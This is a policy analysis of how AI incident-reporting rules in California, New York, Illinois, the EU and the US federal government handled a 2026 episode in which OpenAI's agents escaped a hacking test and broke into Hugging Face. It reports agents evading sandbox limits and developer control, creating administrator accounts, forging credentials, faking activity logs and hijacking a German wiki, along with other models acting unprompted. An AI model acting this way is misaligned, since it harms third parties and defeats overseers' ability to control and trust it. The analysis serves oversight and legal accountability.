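| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody, on OpenAI's account |
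| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public and law enforcement, though not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | OpenAI's responders, who do not yet connect it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | The public |
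| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns what staff had noticed in May and June |

OpenAI's disclosure came 56 days after agents first reached the internet and 24 days after the June alert.

### Who detected it first

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that its own automated monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company said it had already removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement. It concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that AI agents had run the attack, but it did not know which model powered them.

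OpenAI's first account was less clear and could easily have led readers to think that OpenAI had caught the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It acknowledged in the same post that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers before the two companies' teams made contact.

According to the August report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its responders back to ExploitGym, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server's name in its own investigation.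 Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

Hugging Face detected the break-in first. OpenAI had detected some of its agents' earlier misbehaviour, but did not recognise what it would lead to. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI could have identified itself as the source. OpenAI has since estimated that a monitoring system it now uses, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

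### The scale

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

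On 19 July agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, citing the outside investigation by the research group METR.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Neither company reported any injuries.

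### SB 53's four definitions applied

The clause on model weights did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents took credentials, data and source code. It is less clear whether the clause covered their administrator access inside OpenAI's own network, but it also requires an injury, and nobody was injured.

The agents' conduct closely matches the catastrophe clause, since they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the clause does not apply, because the harm fell far short of its casualty and damage thresholds. It is a stretch to call a risk "materialized" when the harm that defines it never occurred. Companies around the world download software and models from Hugging Face, so tampering with them could have spread widely. That might support a broader reading of the clause, but the agents did not tamper with them.

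The clause on loss of control fits the events best. The agents got past OpenAI's network limits, then did so again within about a day of the company restarting its tests. Only the injury requirement keeps the clause from applying, and without it OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had nothing to report. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury wording to late amendments. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* also describes last-minute changes in September 2025, which narrowed the incidents whistleblowers could report.

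That leaves the deception clause, which does not require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the clause's three conditions soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

1. **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, but had no public evidence that the agents had hidden what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in August. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI reported that one agent had stored its own software on the package server under a trusted name, and that others had forged administrator credentials.

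2. **The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** ExploitGym tests hacking, so Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the opposite view, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself.

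3. **The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena found this the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is a long way from a catastrophe. On the other side, the agents chose a real company as a target, broke in without human direction, and had got back onto the internet after OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about. OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented".

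OpenAI therefore had a defensible reason not to report the incident. But the deception clause comes closer to covering it than most of the public debate suggested, especially given the evidence of faked logs. OpenAI decided for itself whether it had to report, and Cal OES could not demand the logs to check that decision.

A mandatory report on the July intrusion would have given the state little new information. With a 15-day deadline running from 20 July, it would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI published a post that already contained more than SB 53's form requires. An earlier report would have been far more useful. If the law had covered what the internal team saw on 26 May, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the break-in.

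The state's other confidential channel, the summaries of risks from internal use, was unlikely to supply the missing information. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, apparently the one behind most of the attack. A summary at the end of that month would have mentioned the model only if OpenAI had already assessed its risks.

### New York and Illinois

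Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force yet, but both use California's four definitions, so they would probably have produced the same result. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, concluded that the incident would not have triggered any of the three laws. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an IAPS memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, was slightly more cautious and judged that it "likely falls below their reporting thresholds". The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have helped only if one of the definitions applied, in which case OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July instead of 4 August.

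### The hearing of 10 August

Two California State Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when news of the intrusion broke. Their briefing paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. It left out the deception clause, which was the most likely to apply in this case.

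Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, testified for the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow did not answer directly. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

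He did not specify which threshold or explain the legal reasoning behind Cal OES's conclusion. Bauer-Kahan listed several thresholds, including those for computing power, spending, deaths or injuries, and damage, and asked whether they gave the state enough information. Snow answered that Cal OES was still evaluating them and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Neither discussed the deception clause.

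Bauer-Kahan also told the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. She did not identify a particular breach; the Midas Project made its detailed accusations against OpenAI the following month. Her other criticism was easier to support. She argued that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn, because a cyberattack could be very serious without causing $1 billion of damage.

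Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not from reports required by law. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53. More than seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing its procedures for responding to reports. Bauer-Kahan expected the review OpenAI had promised to publish would be more helpful than anything the company would have had to file.

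OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally. He told the committees that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and offered to discuss the question once the company had finished its investigation.

### What US authorities learned by other means

OpenAI voluntarily shared information with some authorities. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and Lindsay testified that it was sharing lessons on safe testing with the US and British government AI institutes. OpenAI also reported to the European Commission, under rules that differ from California's. None of these statements shows how much detail US officials received, or how early.

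The public accounts differed considerably in detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the short post that OpenAI published at the time. OpenAI gave more detail at Black Hat and again on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted the alert of 27 June and the internal team's observations in May. OpenAI's July post had mentioned neither, so officials relying on it would not have known to ask about them.

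OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs, which no law required it to do. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 logs and found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. The cause, unlike in OpenAI's case, was that a partner had left a test environment connected to the internet.

MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reported on 3 August that the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing. A separate oversight letter from the Office of Rep. Casar noted that the intrusion appeared to have happened several days before OpenAI knew about it. The IAPS memo suggested further questions for Congress, including how often each developer's internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the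 past year and how many of those events the developer had disclosed. Companies can choose whether to answer such letters unless a committee issues a subpoena. Mission Local reported in September that demands from members of Congress for OpenAI's records had achieved little.

State attorneys general had stronger tools. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a coalition of 15 states on 3 August. In a letter dated the next day, State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion. They suggested that the intrusion might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which exist in many states that have no AI reporting law. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

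California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, but according to the state's November lawsuit, even subpoenas did not quickly produce a full account. These investigations began only after the two companies had publicly disclosed the intrusion. An attorney general can demand records about an incident only after learning that it happened.

Voluntary disclosure also had gaps. Mission Local noted that in early September Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident.

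### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, objecting that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only to models above a compute threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

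The bill's final text gives him a good argument. It would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two fit this case: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The other two were theft or escape of a model's weights and unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm.

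| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone be hurt? | No | Yes, or $1 billion of damage, except under the deception clause |
| Must the model deceive its developer? | No | Only under the deception clause |
| Is there an exclusion for some tests? | No | Yes, under the deception clause |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |

OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in at Hugging Face did not demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", which in SB 1047 meant, broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That would have been its only argument under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it could make a similar argument about "materially increased catastrophic risk", but it has others as well.

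SB 1047's shorter deadline might also have mattered. Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, after OpenAI's public post. If the package server takeover that responders found on 5 July had counted as a critical failure of controls, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. That is the best case for SB 1047, though OpenAI could have replied that on 5 July it knew only about a compromised internal server.

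SB 1047 would also have required developers to undergo annual audits by outside firms and to be able to shut a model down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Mission Local that the state could have been setting up mandatory audits by now. An annual audit might not have caught behaviour that developed over ten weeks, but an auditor might have asked what staff should do when a test raises an alert.

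A Cal OES spokesperson defended the existing law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible because criminals attack technology companies constantly and most such attacks reveal nothing about AI, but here the developer's own models were the attackers. A duty to report cases in which a model breaks into someone else's systems without instructions would still leave out ordinary breaches. Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing out that the state designed SB 53 to be updated.

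### Proposals to change the law

In late August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

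Both would address weaknesses that the incident exposed, but monitoring alone would not inform the state. If the four definitions stayed as they are, a developer could detect a break-in like this one within minutes and still have no duty to report it.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. The objection has less force while most of SB 53's duties fall only on large developers, but it would become stronger if the legislature extended the new rules to smaller companies.

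Arnold and Llerena proposed changing the reporting duty so that developers must report stolen models and loss of control even when no one has been harmed, as well as events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. In an emergency, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account later. They would also give an agency limited power to update the rules and to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details they need until after an incident.

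At the August hearing, Guru also told legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the compute threshold should be lowered. Lowering it would bring more models under SB 53, but their developers would still only have to report incidents that met the same demanding definitions.

California lawmakers returned to the subject in October, when they questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). No amendment to SB 53 appears to have become law by early December. Lawmakers had little time to pass one, because the legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, and the next begins on 7 December.

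SB 53's built-in review is unlikely to solve the problem. A California Assembly analysis describes the Department of Technology's recommendations as a way to redefine which companies the law covers. The legislature would have to act on its own to change which incidents those companies must report.

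## The first incident reports in the EU

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office. By mid-September 2026 the European Commission also knew of two earlier incidents, one in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and another in which they had targeted RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share code written in Ruby.

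| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Escaped a test and broke into the company's servers | Took over an unused website and passed messages there | Used the registry and, researchers say, tried to exploit a flaw |
| When | July 2026 | Two months, from the spring of 2026 | May 2026 |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |
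| When the Commission learned of it | Just before 21 July, by an official's account | Date undisclosed; public by early September | By 18 September; public from 11 September |
| Formal report from OpenAI | Yes | Yes, though accounts conflict | No |
| Was a report owed? | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on disputed facts |

### When the Commission found out

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of their incidents before the public knew. The source is an unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, so the claim deserves some caution. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. If the official was right, the AI Office knew of OpenAI's incident about a day before the public did. It is unclear whether that notice was the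 formal report.

Other EU politicians had no advance notice. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. His complaint doesn't contradict the official's account, because members of parliament don't automatically receive confidential notices sent to the AI Office.

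It is harder to tell when the Commission learned about the German wiki incident. OpenAI's agents occupied the site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relays Reuters.

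Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Reuters account is probably better evidence, because a named spokesperson confirmed the filing to Reuters but declined to give its date. The conflicting accounts still leave doubt about whether OpenAI had reported the incident, which the Commission could resolve by publishing the filing date.

The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems incident published their account on 11 September. They reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

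### Did OpenAI have to report Hugging Face?

Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Their conclusion depends on whether the incident was serious enough and whether the Act covered the models responsible. According to the European Commission, Herbosch sits on its Scientific Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity.

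Nobody was hurt, and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could perhaps claim serious harm to property, but it is easier to argue that the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, a category the Commission's guidelines add. That category may cover only attacks on a developer's own infrastructure, but the agents had also taken over a server inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's better defence would have been that the guidelines are not binding.

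The dispute about the models is harder to resolve. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* (2026), Anselm Küsters of the German think tank cep therefore concluded that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty. He also noted that OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and that Article 55 applies to models already on the market.

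Article 2(8) does have an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. That definition poorly describes agents that escape, reach the internet and attack a company, even though they are acting in the real world.

A much better answer to Küsters rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol was a released product available in Europe and that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. If Sol was on the EU market when the attack happened, OpenAI was no longer testing it "before" release. Sol's involvement could still make the incident reportable even if the research model did most of the damage, because the Act's definition includes incidents that a model leads to indirectly,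 and the Code of Practice starts its deadlines when the developer learns of its model's involvement. On balance, Herbosch and Bastians are right that the incident was reportable.

They also seem right about future incidents. If the research model had acted alone, the attack on Hugging Face would have been just as serious, but the case for a duty to report it would have been much weaker. The AI Office would have had to show that the model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, or that OpenAI's internal use amounted to placing it on the market. Küsters observes that developers carry out their most demanding tests before release, so the reporting gap covers a stage when escapes are especially likely.

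Another case followed within weeks. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. On Küsters's reading, Google's duty to report would depend on whether the model was already on sale, even though the break-ins affected the companies the same way in either case.

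A developer can report an incident as a precaution, so OpenAI's notification to the AI Office does not prove that it was required to report. As act legal notes, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers a good reason to file one when a case is unclear.

### The wiki and RubyGems

The case that OpenAI had to report the wiki takeover is weaker. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days under the Code to report it after learning that its models were involved. Otherwise, OpenAI had no deadline unless one of the four harms in the Act occurred. It is also unclear whether the agents were running on released models, which would matter for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case.

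If the takeover counted as a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it within five days. Its leaders had known about it for weeks by 5 September, so OpenAI would have met that deadline only by filing well before it spoke publicly. Officials might not be able to check this from the report, because the nine items that the Code requires include the dates of the incident but not the date when the developer found out about it.

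Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems case depends on what the agents did. By OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report. By the researchers' account, agents tried to attack a service used by programmers around the world. If the attack failed, it was a near-miss, and under the Code developers are asked for data on near-misses only as background to an incident they are already reporting. In that case, OpenAI may have complied with the law even if the researchers were right.

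Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" quite narrowly, since it had reported only the most serious of its known incidents. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which caused no known damage, and it would then be hard to see a consistent rule in the company's choices. In *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe the wider problem that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

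Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that developers had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This was welcome, but it left the company to decide which events to report.

### From receiving reports to asking questions

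By 26 August, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but most recipients had no known part in those incidents, so the requests were closer to an industry survey than an investigation.

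Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the first requests in two speeches in October. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen gave the first speech on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, at a special meeting on loss of control and on whether humans can still monitor advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports both speeches.

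The Commission had taken a harder public tone by then. On 11 September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission turned to OpenAI and Anthropic individually. Euronews reported on 14 October that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how the companies contained and tested their models. According to Bloomberg's sources, it also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

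A report in November described further questions to the two companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises them:

- how many incidents had happened, and where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission had at least one formal report but was still asking how many incidents there had been.

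Both companies have replied, but neither they nor the Commission has published the replies. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was assessing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be a better argument for the Commission than accusing either company of failing to file a report, because Article 55 itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The Commission would not have to rely on a recital or its own guidelines. The companies could still invoke the research exemption in Article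 2(8), and lawyers doubted in October that the Act applied to testing at all.

### What an Article 91 request can obtain

A developer decides which events to report as incidents and gives its own account of them. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can instead choose what to ask about. It can demand the documentation the Act requires a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying.

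For the three OpenAI incidents, the difference would be considerable:

- **Hugging Face:** the Commission could ask for the alert of 27 June and for the reasons why staff let the test continue. OpenAI would not necessarily include either in a short description of what led to the break-in.
- **The wiki:** it could ask for the first internal messages about the takeover, which would show when the reporting deadline began.
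- **RubyGems:** it could ask for the agents' logs from May, which might settle the disagreement between OpenAI and the researchers, even though OpenAI filed no formal report.

An Article 91 request can also cover information that does not fit on an incident form, such as the total number of escapes in a year or the design of a monitoring system. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. Developers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk a fine. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if at least a third of its members agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

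The Commission's power to request information has two limits. Officials have to know what to ask about, and they learned of RubyGems only after outsiders had found it. A request must also serve to assess compliance with the Act, so a developer could object that its tests of an unreleased model are exempt research, with no compliance to assess. This objection is untested because OpenAI and Anthropic replied to their requests.

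If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. Access to a model would let officials test whether it still tries to escape, but they would need the logs and interviews with witnesses to reconstruct what agents did in May.

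GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, but only because OpenAI agreed to it.

### Who reads the reports

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of parliament, which Pisonero Hernández summarises in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits the incidents of 2026. The Next Web counted slightly fewer people, 36, in the unit that evaluates frontier models. At the end of July, Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

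That is enough people to read incident reports. Under the Code, an incident that takes 12 weeks to resolve produces about five documents: an initial report, two or three updates and a final report. Even 20 such incidents a year would produce about 100 documents, or two a week.

Checking them takes far longer, because the log of a single break-in can contain thousands of events. The safety unit also has to read answers from more than 30 companies, with little more than one member of staff per company. It must evaluate models and read the Model Reports that developers send under the Code as well. The AI Office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

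Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The Commission's pace since then is consistent with their warning. The reported requests to the two companies came about 12 weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure, and officials were still assessing the replies in early December, four and a half months after the disclosure. Understaffing may not be the main reason for the slow pace, because the Commission has to prepare any case carefully enough to survive a court challenge.

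In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, a problem that more staff would not solve. Virkkunen said that developers would have to grant access, where necessary, once the new powers took effect.

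## US federal incident reporting in 2026

By December 2026 the European Commission could fine a developer for a misleading answer, and California could seek penalties from one that failed to report a critical safety incident. The US federal government had no comparable reporting rule. During the autumn the Trump administration tried to obtain incident reports through a pledge, a public warning, technical guidance and finally an offer of leniency, none of which created a legal duty for developers.

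### Voluntary arrangements before the autumn

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025, a few voluntary agreements remained. OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed in 2024 to give NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The agreements also concerned models intended for release, and officials learned about internal use or failed tests mainly when a company chose to tell them.

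On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary review of new models, which works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations.
2. The NSA uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and informs the developer "as appropriate". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, participating developers can also ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.
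3. The developer gives the government 30 days to examine the model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The president can order agencies to build such a system, but the order let developers stay out of it without penalty. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. In practice, developers may have felt more pressure to take part than the order's text suggests, and heise online described the participants as "voluntold". The Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers knew that officials were willing to go further.

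Trump's order used a model's measured ability, whereas Biden's had used training compute. Ability is a better guide to danger, but a developer can't measure it until the model exists, while it can estimate compute before training. The review also depends on the developer planning to release the model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so even a cooperative developer would have had no reason to submit it. The framework was also not due until 1 August, almost three weeks after the break-in.

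The order provided for a clearinghouse where agencies would collect information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, but it relied on existing budgets. The Treasury, which was to lead the work, had not specifically asked for money for it.

### From a pledge to a warning

The administration took four further steps between late September and mid-November.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Request to companies | Legal basis | Consequence of refusing |
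|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Industry accord | Audits, internal monitoring and board oversight | None; a non-binding pledge | No legal penalty |
| About 9 October | Instruction from the Super Intelligence Force | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | No statute cited in press accounts | "Unspecified" |
| 16 October | Key practices from three agencies | Prepare for incidents, investigate them and notify the government | None; voluntary guidance | No legal penalty |
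| 12 November | Advice to federal agencies on leniency | Report critical incidents | Agencies' discretion over enforcement | No new penalty |

On 29 September Trump also signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order requires agencies to use the new term and its abbreviation, SI, in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Federal documents from October onwards therefore refer to "SI agents" and "SI companies".

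Six AI companies signed a separate accord, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It covered precautions for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

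A pledge like this can still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public about their own practices. A signatory that advertised independent audits and never held them would risk such action. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, days after the signing, the FTC raised the threat of legal action against AI companies over product safety. But the accord's reported terms mainly concern what happens inside the companies, and the government learns nothing from an audit whose results stay there.

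Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, at the end of September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website, the Force took its first action, telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to move quickly to repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's leaders warned that they would not accept late reports, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

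The instruction did not bind developers. Eastland describes the Force as telling companies that they were "required" to report or face unspecified consequences, but a task force cannot impose a duty on private companies without a statute or a regulation made under one. The administration could have used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch demand information from industry, or section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC order companies to file special reports. A formal demand under either law would have carried legal consequences for companies that ignored it. Ignoring the Force still risked angering the administration, which could matter a good deal to a company that wanted federal contracts.

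The instruction was also too vague to work as a reporting rule. The public accounts do not give a threshold for what counts as an incident or a list of what a report must contain. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means after an incident happens or after the company detects it. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. That was fairly soon after detection, but the police counted from July and complained of a delay of about two months.

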